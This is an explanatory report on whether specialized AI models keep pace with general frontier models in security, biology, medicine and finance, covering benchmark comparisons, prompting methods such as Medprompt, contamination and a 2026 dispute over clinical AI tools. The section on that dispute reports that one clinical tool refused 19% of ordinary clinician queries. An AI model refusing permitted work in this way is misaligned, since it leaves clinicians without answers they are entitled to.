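# Specialized Models and General Frontier Models on Defensive Tasks in Security, Biology and Medicine

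## Kinds of specialized model, and what counts as keeping pace

A specialized AI model is one that its developers built, or trained further, for a single field such as computer security, biology or medicine. A general frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, trained on broad data for many kinds of task. The GPT, Claude and Gemini series are the best-known examples. Both kinds now do defensive work, such as looking for flaws in software, helping to design vaccines and advising doctors. Hospitals and security teams need to know which kind does this work better when they decide what to buy, and the answer also matters for policy. Some people propose a pause, meaning a halt or limit on training more capable general models. A pause would do defenders little harm if specialized models can do the defensive work, but it may do them a lot of harm otherwise.

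Specialized models are hard to compare with general frontier models because people use "specialized" for several different things and rarely say what a specialized model is supposed to keep pace with.

### Defensive tasks

A defensive task aims to prevent or repair harm. In security, that means finding vulnerabilities (software flaws an attacker could use), deciding which ones matter, patching them, and sorting through alerts from monitoring systems. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman writes in *The Defender’s Window* that AI now does the first review of almost all of the company's initial security alerts. In biology, defensive tasks include detecting outbreaks early and designing vaccines, and in medicine they are diagnosis and treatment.

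These tasks are defensive only in their aim. Whoever finds an unpatched flaw can report it or exploit it. Brockman, who works for a company that sells the tools he recommends, argues that defenders urgently need to search their own systems because attackers will soon have the same tools. Biology has the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes a test of whether a model can identify which of five near-identical proteins binds to a target. OpenAI classifies the test under biological risk, but drug designers want the same ability. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, adds that biological weaknesses are far harder to patch than software ones, which suggests that a skill both sides share is more useful to the attacker in biology. Medicine seems to be less of a problem, since a better diagnosis is of little use to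 anyone who means harm.

### Five things called specialized

Language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, when they are trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. A developer can restrict that text to one field from the start. Bolton, Venigalla and colleagues (2024) trained *BioMedLM*, a model of 2.7 billion parameters, only on biomedical abstracts and articles from PubMed, going through the 34.6 billion tokens more than eight times. Starting from scratch also let them change the vocabulary. "Thrombin", a clotting protein, is a single token in BioMedLM, while the older GPT-2 vocabulary splits it into "th", "rom" and "bin". In small trial models, that change alone raised accuracy on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, from 33.05% to 34.98%. BloombergGPT, a finance model, was trained in a similar way, but with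 general text mixed in.

Once trained, BioMedLM could continue a PubMed article but was poor at answering questions, so its developers fine-tuned it. Fine-tuning is further training on worked examples of a task, such as questions paired with correct answers.

Few organizations want to pay for pretraining when somebody else has already done it, so the more common approach is to train an existing model further on a field's text. *Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this step, continued pretraining, from fine-tuning. Continued pretraining uses raw, unlabeled text to change the model's underlying knowledge, while fine-tuning uses labeled examples to fit the model to a task. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the networking company Cisco used continued pretraining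 to build the security model Foundation-Sec-8B. The team started with Llama 3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta (one that anyone can download and run), and trained it on about 5 billion tokens of security text. They had gathered over 4 tebibytes of raw web pages and kept about 0.6% of it.

A frontier developer can also tune its own flagship model. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-5.5, for example, is a version of GPT-5.5 with extra biology training and looser refusal rules, and only approved organizations may use it.

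Sequence models, by contrast, learn from protein or DNA sequences, or from three-dimensional structures, and hardly at all from human language. RFdiffusion3, which the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design released in December 2025, designs proteins at the level of individual atoms and cannot take questions in English. NTI reports that specialized models beat "general-purpose" DNA models at predicting gene expression, but "general-purpose" here means trained on DNA for many genomic tasks and does not refer to language models such as GPT or Claude.

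Finally, some specialized products do not contain a specialized model, or do not have to. UpToDate Expert AI, from the medical publisher Wolters Kluwer, answers doctors' questions by retrieval, which means that software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and a language model then writes an answer from them. The publisher Elsevier describes the same two steps for its rival product in *Which large language models (LLMs) does ClinicalKey use?* Retrieval does not prevent the language model from drawing on its own knowledge. Wolters Kluwer instructs its system to use only UpToDate articles, but the company's evaluation of its own product, *A Measured Approach to Evaluating AI at the Point of Care* (Dardas, Rabinowitz and colleagues), flagged 608 of 15,681 claims as possibly coming from elsewhere. Retrieval can also make answers worse. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform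 Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which this happened because the search returned the wrong material or the model used it badly.

Most such products also have a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, splits up the work and checks its output. Wolters Kluwer mentions several language models and more than 30 proprietary agents. In security, OpenAI sells a package named Daybreak, whose harness runs frontier models through a fixed loop of listing the systems to protect, finding flaws, validating them, assigning them to someone, fixing them and proving the fix.

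These differences matter for the argument about pausing. BioMedLM and RFdiffusion3 do not depend on frontier language models. Foundation-Sec-8B needed a general base model, but that model is already public and would remain available during a pause. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and Daybreak are frontier models with something added, so their successes are poor evidence that defenders could do without progress in general models.

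### Four comparisons

Google's MedGemma shows how much a specialized model's apparent success depends on which general model it is compared with. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google made MedGemma by further training Gemma 3, its general open-weight model, on medical data. On MedQA, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 74.9%, MedGemma 86.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading general model, 93.9%. Medical training raised the score by about 11 points but left MedGemma nearly 8 points behind Gemini. Google made all three models, so it had no obvious reason to favor one, though it did have a reason to show that medical training works.

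Comparing a specialized model with its own base model isolates what specialization adds only if nothing else changes, and often something else does. MedGemma's score includes test-time scaling (extra computation spent on each answer), which the published results do not list for Gemma 3, so part of the 11-point difference may come from that computation rather than from medical training. BioMedLM was trained from scratch and has no base model, so Bolton and colleagues compared it with GPT-Neo, which has nearly the same size and design but was trained on general English. After fine-tuning, GPT-Neo reached 37.7% on MedQA, against 50.3% for BioMedLM.

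Medical models have done poorly in careful versions of this test. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compared ten medical language models with the exact models they came from, chose the best prompt for each one separately and checked whether the differences could be due to chance. On questions about clinical notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model won 26.7% of the comparisons, tied 16.7% and lost 56.7%. The papers that introduced these models mostly reported gains, but none tested for statistical significance, and several never ran the base model. Three of the study's five authors listed an affiliation with Abridge, which sells AI software to hospitals.

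A buyer needs to know how a specialized model compares with **the best general model of the same date**. Specialized models can keep pace by this standard. On *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of research problems in materials science, further training raised a mid-sized Qwen model's score from 36.7% to 55.4%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7%. The difference is within the margin of error, so the result is best read as a tie. The specialized model also came from the same project as the benchmark.

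A weak general model or a mismatch in date or size commonly spoils the comparison. Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B beat GPT-4o-mini by 72.0% to 65.9% at matching vulnerability reports to the type of weakness behind them, but GPT-4o-mini was OpenAI's small, cheap model, so the result is weak evidence of how Foundation-Sec-8B compared with the frontier of April 2025. Vishwanath and colleagues queried the clinical tool OpenEvidence in September 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November, a gap that can matter when new versions arrive every few months. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* (Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues, 2026) ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet second and MedGemma third among ten models. The smallest had a billion parameters, and the developers of the top two do not disclose theirs. The ranking helps someone choose among those ten models,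 but it cannot show how much of any gap is due to medical training.

The most relevant comparison for a pause is between a specialist and later general models, because a pause gives up the next general model. It is also the comparison that a specialist's developer has least reason to run. In *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for teaching, which is not a defensive field, general models matched or passed two education specialists within months of their release, through ordinary version updates. A specialist's developer could repeat the training on the newer base model, but *ELBench* leaves open whether that would restore the advantage.

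**At equal cost.** Sellergren and colleagues put the computing cost of the most expensive model in their study at 500 times that of the smallest MedGemma, which has 4 billion parameters. A specialized model that is less accurate on individual questions may still be the better purchase if running it on every X-ray in a hospital, or every file in a codebase, costs no more than running a frontier model on a few of them. The specialized model also sometimes scores higher. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays that Google had kept out of development, the small MedGemma scored 48.1 against 37.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a measure that combines missed findings and false alarms. How far a lower price can make up for lower accuracy depends on the task. If an automatic test rejects a wrong patch, the model can try again, but a patient may act on the first answer.

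### Reading the scores

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a test catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, of which 10 contain a vulnerability. A scanner that flags 8 of the 10 has a sensitivity of 80%. If it also flags 99 of the 990 harmless functions, its false positive rate is 10%. Only 8 of its 107 warnings are then real, even though a 10% false positive rate may sound tolerable. Neither figure is much use alone. For example, a scanner that flags everything has perfect sensitivity.

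Cisco's team ran into this problem while collecting its training data. Its first filter kept any document containing one of about 800 security terms. The filter missed little but let in a lot of irrelevant text, so the team built a small classifier to improve on it. False positives also make Wolters Kluwer's 608 suspect claims hard to interpret. They are 3.9% of the total, but Dardas and colleagues estimate that their test wrongly flags between 1% and 4% of claims, so the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 3%.

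A pass rate is the share of tasks that a model completes correctly, so 15 working patches for 50 bugs is a pass rate of 30%. The rate depends on how many attempts the model gets at each task. Developers write "pass@1" for success on a single try and "pass@4" for at least one success in four. A model with an independent 30% chance of success on each try has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@4 of about 76% (1 − 0.7⁴). OpenAI's system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 uses pass@1 for most tests and pass@4 for the protein-binding one. The extra attempts are useful only to the extent that the user can tell which one worked.

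Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. A model that can solve half the questions on a 100-question exam will score about 70 if it also memorized the answers to 40 of them during training. Suspicion usually falls on general models because their developers train them on so much of the public internet. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, a news article on the dispute over clinical AI, reports that peer reviewers raised this objection to a study in which general models did better. One remedy is to keep the test private, as OpenAI does with the laboratory data in its Labwork Bench, but then outsiders cannot check the result.

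Specialized models can also score better on a test because they were trained on similar questions. Google trained MedGemma on MedQA's practice questions and on about 200,000 synthetic ones. Many of the synthetic questions are presumably close to MedQA's in style, since Google prompted Gemini with MedQA examples to write them. This is legitimate, because the exam questions themselves were not used for training, but it is good preparation for one particular exam. On the text questions of MedXpertQA, a harder test that Google did not use at any stage of MedGemma's development, MedGemma scored 25.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 43.1%, a gap of more than 17 points compared with under 8 on MedQA. The gap probably widened partly because strong models score close together near the top of an easy test. Contamination could also have contributed, since Google gives no assurance that Gemini had never seen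 MedXpertQA.

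## Finance and medical language models overtaken by GPT-4

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a language model for finance, and OpenAI released GPT-4. By July researchers had run GPT-4 on the five public finance tests that Bloomberg had used, and it scored higher than BloombergGPT on four. Something similar happened in medicine, but more slowly, and the meaning of the scores was more open to debate.

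### BloombergGPT

In *BloombergGPT*, Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) describe a 50-billion-parameter model that they trained from scratch. Their corpus contained about 709 billion tokens, 51% from financial documents and 49% from general text, and they trained the model on 569 billion of them. The financial documents dated from 2007 to 2022. Most were web pages from sites with financial content, and Bloomberg's own articles made up only 0.7% of the corpus. The general text was included because Bloomberg also wanted the model to handle ordinary language tasks. *FinGPT* (2023), which presents an open rival, puts the cost of training BloombergGPT at $2.67 million.

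Bloomberg compared its model with three general models, GPT-NeoX, OPT-66B and BLOOM-176B. BloombergGPT came first on four of the five public tasks and missed first place on the fifth, finding names in documents, by 0.2 points. The gap was sometimes much wider on the company's internal tests. In judging whether a news story was good or bad for a company's investors, BloombergGPT scored 79.6 and the next best model 21.0. But all three rivals were open models, which were then well behind the frontier. Wu and colleagues chose them partly because they could get access to them. They could not run even GPT-3, and no OpenAI model appears in their finance results.

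Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) supplied the missing comparison in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* The team, from Queen's University in Canada and the bank J.P. Morgan, ran GPT-4 themselves and copied BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper, since Bloomberg had not released the model. They also listed the best small model fine-tuned for each task. The scores below are out of 100. They are F1 scores, which account for both missed items and false alarms, except in the row on earnings reports, which gives accuracy.

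| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news sentences | 51.1 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment toward a particular subject | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Questions on earnings reports that need arithmetic | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |
| Relations between entities in company filings | not tested | 46.9 | 56.3 |

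The two teams did not use identical test questions. Li and colleagues used a version of the headline data with six labels, while Bloomberg's had nine, so GPT-4's lead of about four points on headlines is doubtful. Such differences cannot explain its lead of more than 30 points on the earnings reports. ChatGPT, OpenAI's weaker model, also beat BloombergGPT on the earnings reports but lost to it on headlines and names, so a general model had to be quite strong to replace the specialized one.

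Bloomberg's archive may still have been useful training data. GPT-4 is probably much larger than BloombergGPT, and a model of GPT-4's size with the same archive added to its training data might have outperformed GPT-4. But on most of these tasks, the financial text improved performance by less than the difference between an open general model and GPT-4.

### Medical exams and Medprompt

*BioGPT* (October 2022) describes a small model with the same design as GPT-2, trained on 15 million PubMed abstracts. The model set a record on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts. Its developers did not test it on licensing-exam questions, which soon became the usual test, so it has no score to compare with those of its successors.

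Google's Med-PaLM followed in December 2022. It began as Flan-PaLM, a general model of 540 billion parameters that Google had tuned to follow instructions. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, report that Flan-PaLM answered 67.6% of the MedQA licensing questions correctly with careful prompting, about 17 points more than BioMedLM. Human evaluators found important gaps in its longer answers, so the team tuned it further with examples from clinicians and called the result Med-PaLM. This tuning did not raise the exam score. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) reports scores of 67.2% for Med-PaLM and 86.5% for its successor, Med-PaLM 2. Med-PaLM 2 combined medical fine-tuning with a better base model and more elaborate prompting, so medical training can explain only part of the improvement.

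*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), a Microsoft study, found that GPT-4 beat Flan-PaLM on all but one dataset, even with deliberately plain prompts. GPT-4 scored 81.4% on MedQA when given five fixed worked examples, but Med-PaLM 2 passed that score two months later.

Microsoft replied in November 2023 with *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Medprompt, a method for getting better answers from GPT-4 without retraining it. The researchers had reason to want GPT-4 to outperform specialized models, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and one of them worked at OpenAI, but four of them had also helped build a specialized model, BioGPT.

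Medprompt starts with practice questions whose answers are known. An embedding model turns each question into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for questions with similar meanings. GPT-4 then writes out its reasoning for each question and picks an answer. If the answer is correct, the software stores the question with its vector, reasoning and answer. If not, it discards the question, since the reasoning is presumably bad too.

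For each new exam question, the software computes a vector and finds the five practice questions whose vectors are closest. The distance between two vectors *u* and *v* is 1 − (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖), which is zero when they point in the same direction. The prompt contains the five practice questions as worked examples, with GPT-4's own reasoning, followed by the new question. The software has GPT-4 reason through the new question five times, shuffling the answer options each time, and takes the most common answer.

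Shuffling the options counters language models' tendency to favor certain positions in a list. A model that leans toward option A when it is unsure will choose a different drug each time the order changes, so its guesses are spread across the options and rarely win the vote. If the model has better grounds for an answer, it should keep choosing that answer when the order changes.

With Medprompt, GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA, 3.7 points above Med-PaLM 2. Using 20 examples and 11 votes raised this only to 90.6%. When Nori and colleagues added Medprompt's parts one at a time, the written reasoning contributed the most, 3.4 points, and the worked examples and shuffled voting contributed 2.2 each, although these figures depend on the order in which the parts were added. In a separate test, GPT-4 scored 86.9% with reasoning it had written itself, compared with 83.8% with the examples clinicians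 had written for Med-PaLM 2.

These results, often cited as a victory of a general model over a specialized one, are at least as much about prompting. With no change to its parameters, GPT-4 trailed Med-PaLM 2 on seven of nine medical datasets when given the simpler prompt, but led on eight and tied on the other with Medprompt. Prompting also helped Med-PaLM 2, whose developers used as many as 44 calls to the model for a single question and reported whichever method worked best on each dataset. Nori and colleagues took those scores from Google's papers and did not try Medprompt on Med-PaLM 2, so it remains unclear which model would have won with equal prompting. They did show that a model could score above 90% without medical fine-tuning. Medprompt was not specific to medicine either, and raised GPT-4's scores by about seven points both on the medical datasets and on eight other exams in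 subjects such as law, accounting and nursing.

The researchers set aside a fifth of the questions until the prompt was final, and GPT-4 did slightly better on those (91.3%) than on the rest (90.6%). This rules out a prompt fitted too closely to the test, but GPT-4 could still have seen the questions in training. An earlier check found no sign that it had memorized them, though no outside check can be conclusive. All the questions were multiple choice, and the researchers warned against reading the scores as evidence of how GPT-4 would do with patients.

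Many newer general models do part of what Medprompt did, writing out their reasoning without a special prompt. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) classes Medprompt as a run-time strategy, meaning that the extra computation happens when the model answers, not in training. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 93.9% on MedQA, above the Medprompt record.

### Medical models against their own base models

Comparing GPT-4 with Med-PaLM 2 could not isolate the effect of medical training. To do that, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) at Carnegie Mellon and Johns Hopkins compared seven medical language models with the base models they were adapted from. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, an earlier version of the ten-model study described above, used exam-style questions with three worked examples in each prompt. The medical version did significantly better than its base model in 12.1%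 of the comparisons, tied in 49.8% and did significantly worse in 38.2%.

For each dataset, each model used the prompt that did best on a separate batch of questions, out of 110 combinations of 11 formats and 10 sets of worked examples. Separate prompts are necessary because small changes in wording or layout can move a model's score by several points, and a layout that suits one model often does not suit another. Suppose two models are equally good and each scores between 60% and 66% depending on the format. A researcher who finds the best format for the medical model and uses it for both will record 66% for the medical model and perhaps 63% for the other, a gap caused entirely by how the format was chosen.

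Jeong and colleagues measured how much the comparison method affects the results. With no worked examples, a separate prompt for each model and a test for statistical significance, the medical models won 9.4% of comparisons. When the researchers chose the prompt to suit the medical model and counted any difference in score as a win, the figure rose to 70.5%. Part of that rise comes from eliminating ties, since two identical models would then each win about half the comparisons.

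The 38% loss rate probably overstates how much medical knowledge these models had lost. In a second round, the researchers forced every model to choose one of the answer letters, and losses fell to 14.7%, with 74.1% ties and 11.2% wins. Many medical models seem to have known roughly as much as before but become worse at answering in the expected form. One exception was BioMistral-7B, which beat its base model on 46% of the datasets and lost on none, although both had low scores. In the extended study, Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned both members of each pair on the test's own practice questions. The medical models then scored an average of 1.6 points higher than their base models on exam-style questions, but not on questions about clinical notes.

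Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models*, tested medical and general models on material that the medical models were unlikely to have seen in training, including 347 recent case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Several of the researchers had built a medical model, MedAlpaca, and they had expected the medical models to do better. OpenBioLLM-70B got 74.1% of the journal's cases right, and the general Llama 3 model of the same size got 74.6%. Among the small versions, OpenBioLLM-8B got 30.0% and Llama 3 got 64.3%.

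That second gap is suspiciously large. Dorfner and colleagues did not search for the best prompt for each model, and OpenBioLLM-8B scored 17.9% on a second set of cases, which is close to guessing and suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. They also compared the medical models with Llama versions that Meta had tuned to follow instructions, while OpenBioLLM-8B's developers had started from the version without that tuning. Some of the 34-point gap may therefore come from Meta's instruction tuning. The reason for the gap hardly matters to a hospital choosing between the two models as they come.

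The same results show how quickly a newer general model can overtake a specialized one. Med42-70B, a medical version of Llama 2, scored 56.5% on the *New England Journal* cases, compared with 43.5% for the general Llama 2 chat model. The later 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored higher than Med42-70B with about a ninth of the parameters.

More recent pairs of medical and general models show much the same pattern. *CareMedEval dataset* (Bonzi, Guiggi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 534 questions from French exams in which medical students critique a research article. MedGemma answered 28% of them exactly right, and its base model, Gemma 3, answered 27%. II-Medical-8B scored 13% and the general Qwen3-8B 19%, the only statistically significant gap between a medical model and its general counterpart. Bonzi and colleagues gave every model the same fixed prompt, so the smaller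 differences mean little.

The best recent case for medical training is *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) by Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, who worked on a state-funded hospital project at the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. They filtered 428 million German web documents down to 7.3 million medical ones and used these to continue pretraining three open-weight models. The extra training made the models worse at following instructions, so the team blended each model's parameters with the original model's to restore that ability.

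Medical training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B on German medical questions from 59.1% to 65.3% and that of Mistral-7B from 49.7% to 56.5%. Mistral Small, a stronger model with 24 billion parameters, gained only three points, from 71.9% to 74.9%. Doll and colleagues then had GPT-4.1-mini judge pairs of written answers. Against the original Mistral Small, Qwen's win rate rose from 9% to 31% after medical training, while the medical version of Mistral Small lost to the original. Doll and colleagues call their small models competitive with the larger one, but this is a generous description because Qwen still loses most of the time. The gains over the original small models are still substantial, perhaps because those models had seen relatively little German medical text.

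The blending also made the medical version of Mistral-7B mix languages in 207 of 216 test answers, compared with 12 for the original. The Qwen version did not have this problem.

### Where small tuned models still win

Small tuned models still beat GPT-4 on some tasks in 2023. In tests by Li and colleagues, they led by 9 points at classifying headlines and relations, and by 26 points at finding names. These tasks require little reasoning and depend more on labeling conventions, such as whether "Mr. Musk" or only "Musk" counts as the name, or whether to tag a news agency that a headline mentions as its source. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model cannot determine which convention is wanted unless the prompt explains it. A tuned model can learn the convention from thousands of labeled examples.

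The best model at finding names was a conditional random field, a statistical method that predates large language models. It scored 82.7 after training on similar financial agreements but only 17.2 after training on general text. A small tuned model is therefore useful only when its inputs resemble its training data. It also needs labeled examples for every new task. Li and colleagues argue that using one general model for many tasks can cost less than tuning a separate model for each.

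Medicine has similar tasks. *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification*, a systematic review, describes a study in which a small model with clinical pretraining and task-specific tuning did better than the much larger GPT-3 on hospital records. In another study in the review, researchers tuned a small model to spot notes that mention active bleeding, so that an alert recommending blood thinners would reach the right patients. A hospital may need to run this kind of check on every admission, so a small model's low cost matters. But the review's comparison is with GPT-3, and Li and colleagues ran their tests in July 2023. Frontier models have improved so much since then that a buyer would need to repeat these comparisons before relying on them.

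Privacy is the other main argument for small models. Doll and colleagues say that data-protection rules make it impractical for German hospitals to send patient records to an outside company's model, so the hospitals need a model they can run themselves. Size then becomes a constraint. Dorfner and colleagues ran their small models on a single data-center graphics processor but needed four for the 70-billion-parameter models.

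This is a good argument for local models, but hospitals can also download general open-weight models, and the general Mistral Small beat the specialized 7-billion-parameter models in the German study. Medical training helps most when a hospital's hardware cannot run the larger model. In that case the medical version of Qwen2.5-7B looks like a better choice than the original, since the judge preferred its answers about two times in three.

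## Clinical AI tools tested against frontier models in 2026

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are two of the best-known AI products for doctors. In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study in which three general models beat both products. Within weeks, another team reported the reverse for OpenEvidence, using a survey that the company had run and paid for.

### The *Nature Medicine* study

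In *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Oermann and colleagues (2026) updated their 2025 comparison, using newer general models and a new test. The researchers, from the hospital system NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin, used 500 MedQA questions and 500 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations, which comes with grading criteria based on physicians' opinions. The new test was 100 queries that clinicians typed into NYU Langone's private version of GPT during routine care.

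Twelve US physicians rated the answers to those 100 queries without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians rated each answer from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The team also tested Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, because clinicians come across it anyway. The table combines these ratings with the benchmark scores from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

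| System | MedQA (%) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Physicians' rating (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

Claude beat OpenEvidence on MedQA by three questions out of 500, which could easily be luck. The HealthBench gaps are much larger. All 12 physicians ranked the three frontier models above both clinical tools, though the gaps in their ratings look small. They agreed much less about individual answers, reaching only 0.10 to 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, although their scores were within a point of each other about nine times in ten. The average ratings are therefore more trustworthy than the ratings of any single answer.

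The two clinical tools lost points for different reasons. UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the queries, while the frontier models and OpenEvidence refused 1% to 3%. OpenEvidence had the lowest average score for clarity, at 2.84. The researchers found no significant difference between the systems in harmful content or invented facts, but a test of 100 queries can easily miss a difference in rare errors.

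At a reviewer's request, the team also sorted the physicians' written comments on low-scoring answers. For OpenEvidence, 13 comments complained of disorganization and 12 of leaving out something important for safety, while each frontier model had two to four safety omissions. Factual errors were rare for all the systems (four for OpenEvidence and one to three for each frontier model). Vishwanath and colleagues conclude that OpenEvidence's weakness was "communication, not knowledge". That conclusion seems a little generous, given the safety omissions. The comments were optional, and the team created the categories after reading them, so these counts are only a rough guide.

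The clinical tools' overall ratings were about the same as those of Google's free summaries, even though an individual UpToDate subscription costs about $699 a year. OpenEvidence is free to verified US clinicians and earns money from advertising. However, Google's summaries drew seven complaints of factual error, compared with four for OpenEvidence and two for UpToDate.

### The dispute

OpenEvidence, which investors had valued at $12 billion earlier in the year, wrote to the journal to demand a retraction and a public apology. The company alleged "irredeemable methodological flaws" and an undisclosed conflict of interest, Spichak reports. The journal's published peer review file shows that reviewers had already raised several of the same methodological objections.

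One objection was contamination: MedQA and HealthBench are public, so the models may have trained on their questions. A reviewer added that such tests partly measure how new a model is, which favors companies that release new versions often. The researchers replied mainly by pointing to the 100 clinician queries, which had never been published and on which the frontier models still came out ahead. This is good evidence that contamination did not produce the ranking, though it may still have inflated the MedQA and HealthBench scores.

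OpenEvidence is also in a weak position to object to exam questions. It had earlier advertised a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*. In September 2026 it announced a perfect score on MedQA for a new model named Darwin.

The dates of the answers are a more serious problem for the two public benchmarks. The researchers collected OpenEvidence's answers in September 2025 and UpToDate's in November 2025. During the review, they replaced the original general models with newer ones, which they queried in February 2026, but they did not retest the clinical tools on these benchmarks. Some of the gap may therefore be due to three to five months of general progress. This problem does not affect the 100 clinician queries, which the team put to every system in February.

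Another complaint was about using models as graders. Vishwanath and colleagues originally had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grade the HealthBench answers, so OpenAI had made the benchmark, the grader and the top-scoring model. In the final version, they used a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 instead. OpenEvidence's score fell from 74.3 to 62.6, apparently for the same answers, which shows how much a score can depend on the grader. The new graders were also the three general models being tested. When a reviewer pointed out that the grading was still circular, the researchers agreed to treat the physicians' ratings as their primary evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

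*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) gives independent reason to distrust such graders. It compares frontier models with physicians on 9,217 scored responses and reports that the models often disagreed with the physicians and with each other. It also reports that PrecepTron, a language model fine-tuned on a small number of cases, scored answers consistently at a physician's level. If this is right, a specialized model grades medical answers better than frontier models do, though the result comes from PrecepTron's own developers.

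Presentation can also sway physicians' ratings. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, told Spichak that holistic ratings would favor frontier models because they are more fluent and conversational. One of the journal's reviewers had suggested matching the answers' length or format, but the researchers declined, arguing that a product's layout and wordiness affect how useful it is to a clinician. That is a good reason for a buyer, but it means the ratings cannot separate medical competence from presentation. If the overall rating is a plain average of the four scores, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on correctness, completeness and safety, so poor clarity explains only part of its deficit. This assumes that clear writing did not lead the physicians to give higher marks for correctness.

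UpToDate objected to a "limited, non-reproducible sample". The researchers published their rating criteria and some sample queries, but not all 100, so nobody else can repeat the test. Clinicians had typed the queries into a GPT system, perhaps because they were the kind of question that GPT answers well, so the sample may also favor GPT.

The alleged conflict of interest is harder to assess. OpenEvidence said the researchers had asked it for an API (which lets outside software query a model directly) to build a competing medical AI for their own hospital. The company said it refused, and then "this paper coincidentally appeared". Eric Oermann, replying for the team, said they had disclosed relevant interests under the rules of their institution and the journal, and declined to comment further. The researchers recommend that hospitals develop their own models and use them alongside general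 ones, which fits the company's account of what they wanted. Even if they had this motive, it would not show that the 12 blinded physicians misjudged the answers.

The refusal may also have affected the test. The researchers queried the general models through APIs but had to type questions into the clinical tools in a browser, where hidden instructions and length limits can alter an answer. The reviewers counted this against the study, though the researchers had no other way to test the tools.

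### The OpenEvidence preprint

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had access to OpenEvidence's API. They took 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026 and compared its answers with those of Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, all with web search switched on. For each question, a physician in the relevant specialty saw two unlabeled answers side by side and chose the better one or called a tie on each of five measures. The 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons.

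The main measure is the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also came first on usefulness, completeness, ease of checking and quality of sources, and its largest lead was on sources (+38.8). Many preferences were mild, and when Feng and colleagues counted only answers that a physician called much better, OpenEvidence's accuracy score fell to +9.6.

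None of the researchers is affiliated with OpenEvidence, but the company helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% completed the evaluation. About half of those who completed it had OpenEvidence accounts. Feng did the statistical analysis without knowing which system was which, and the team released the questions, answers and ratings, so outsiders can check far more of this study than of the *Nature Medicine* study.

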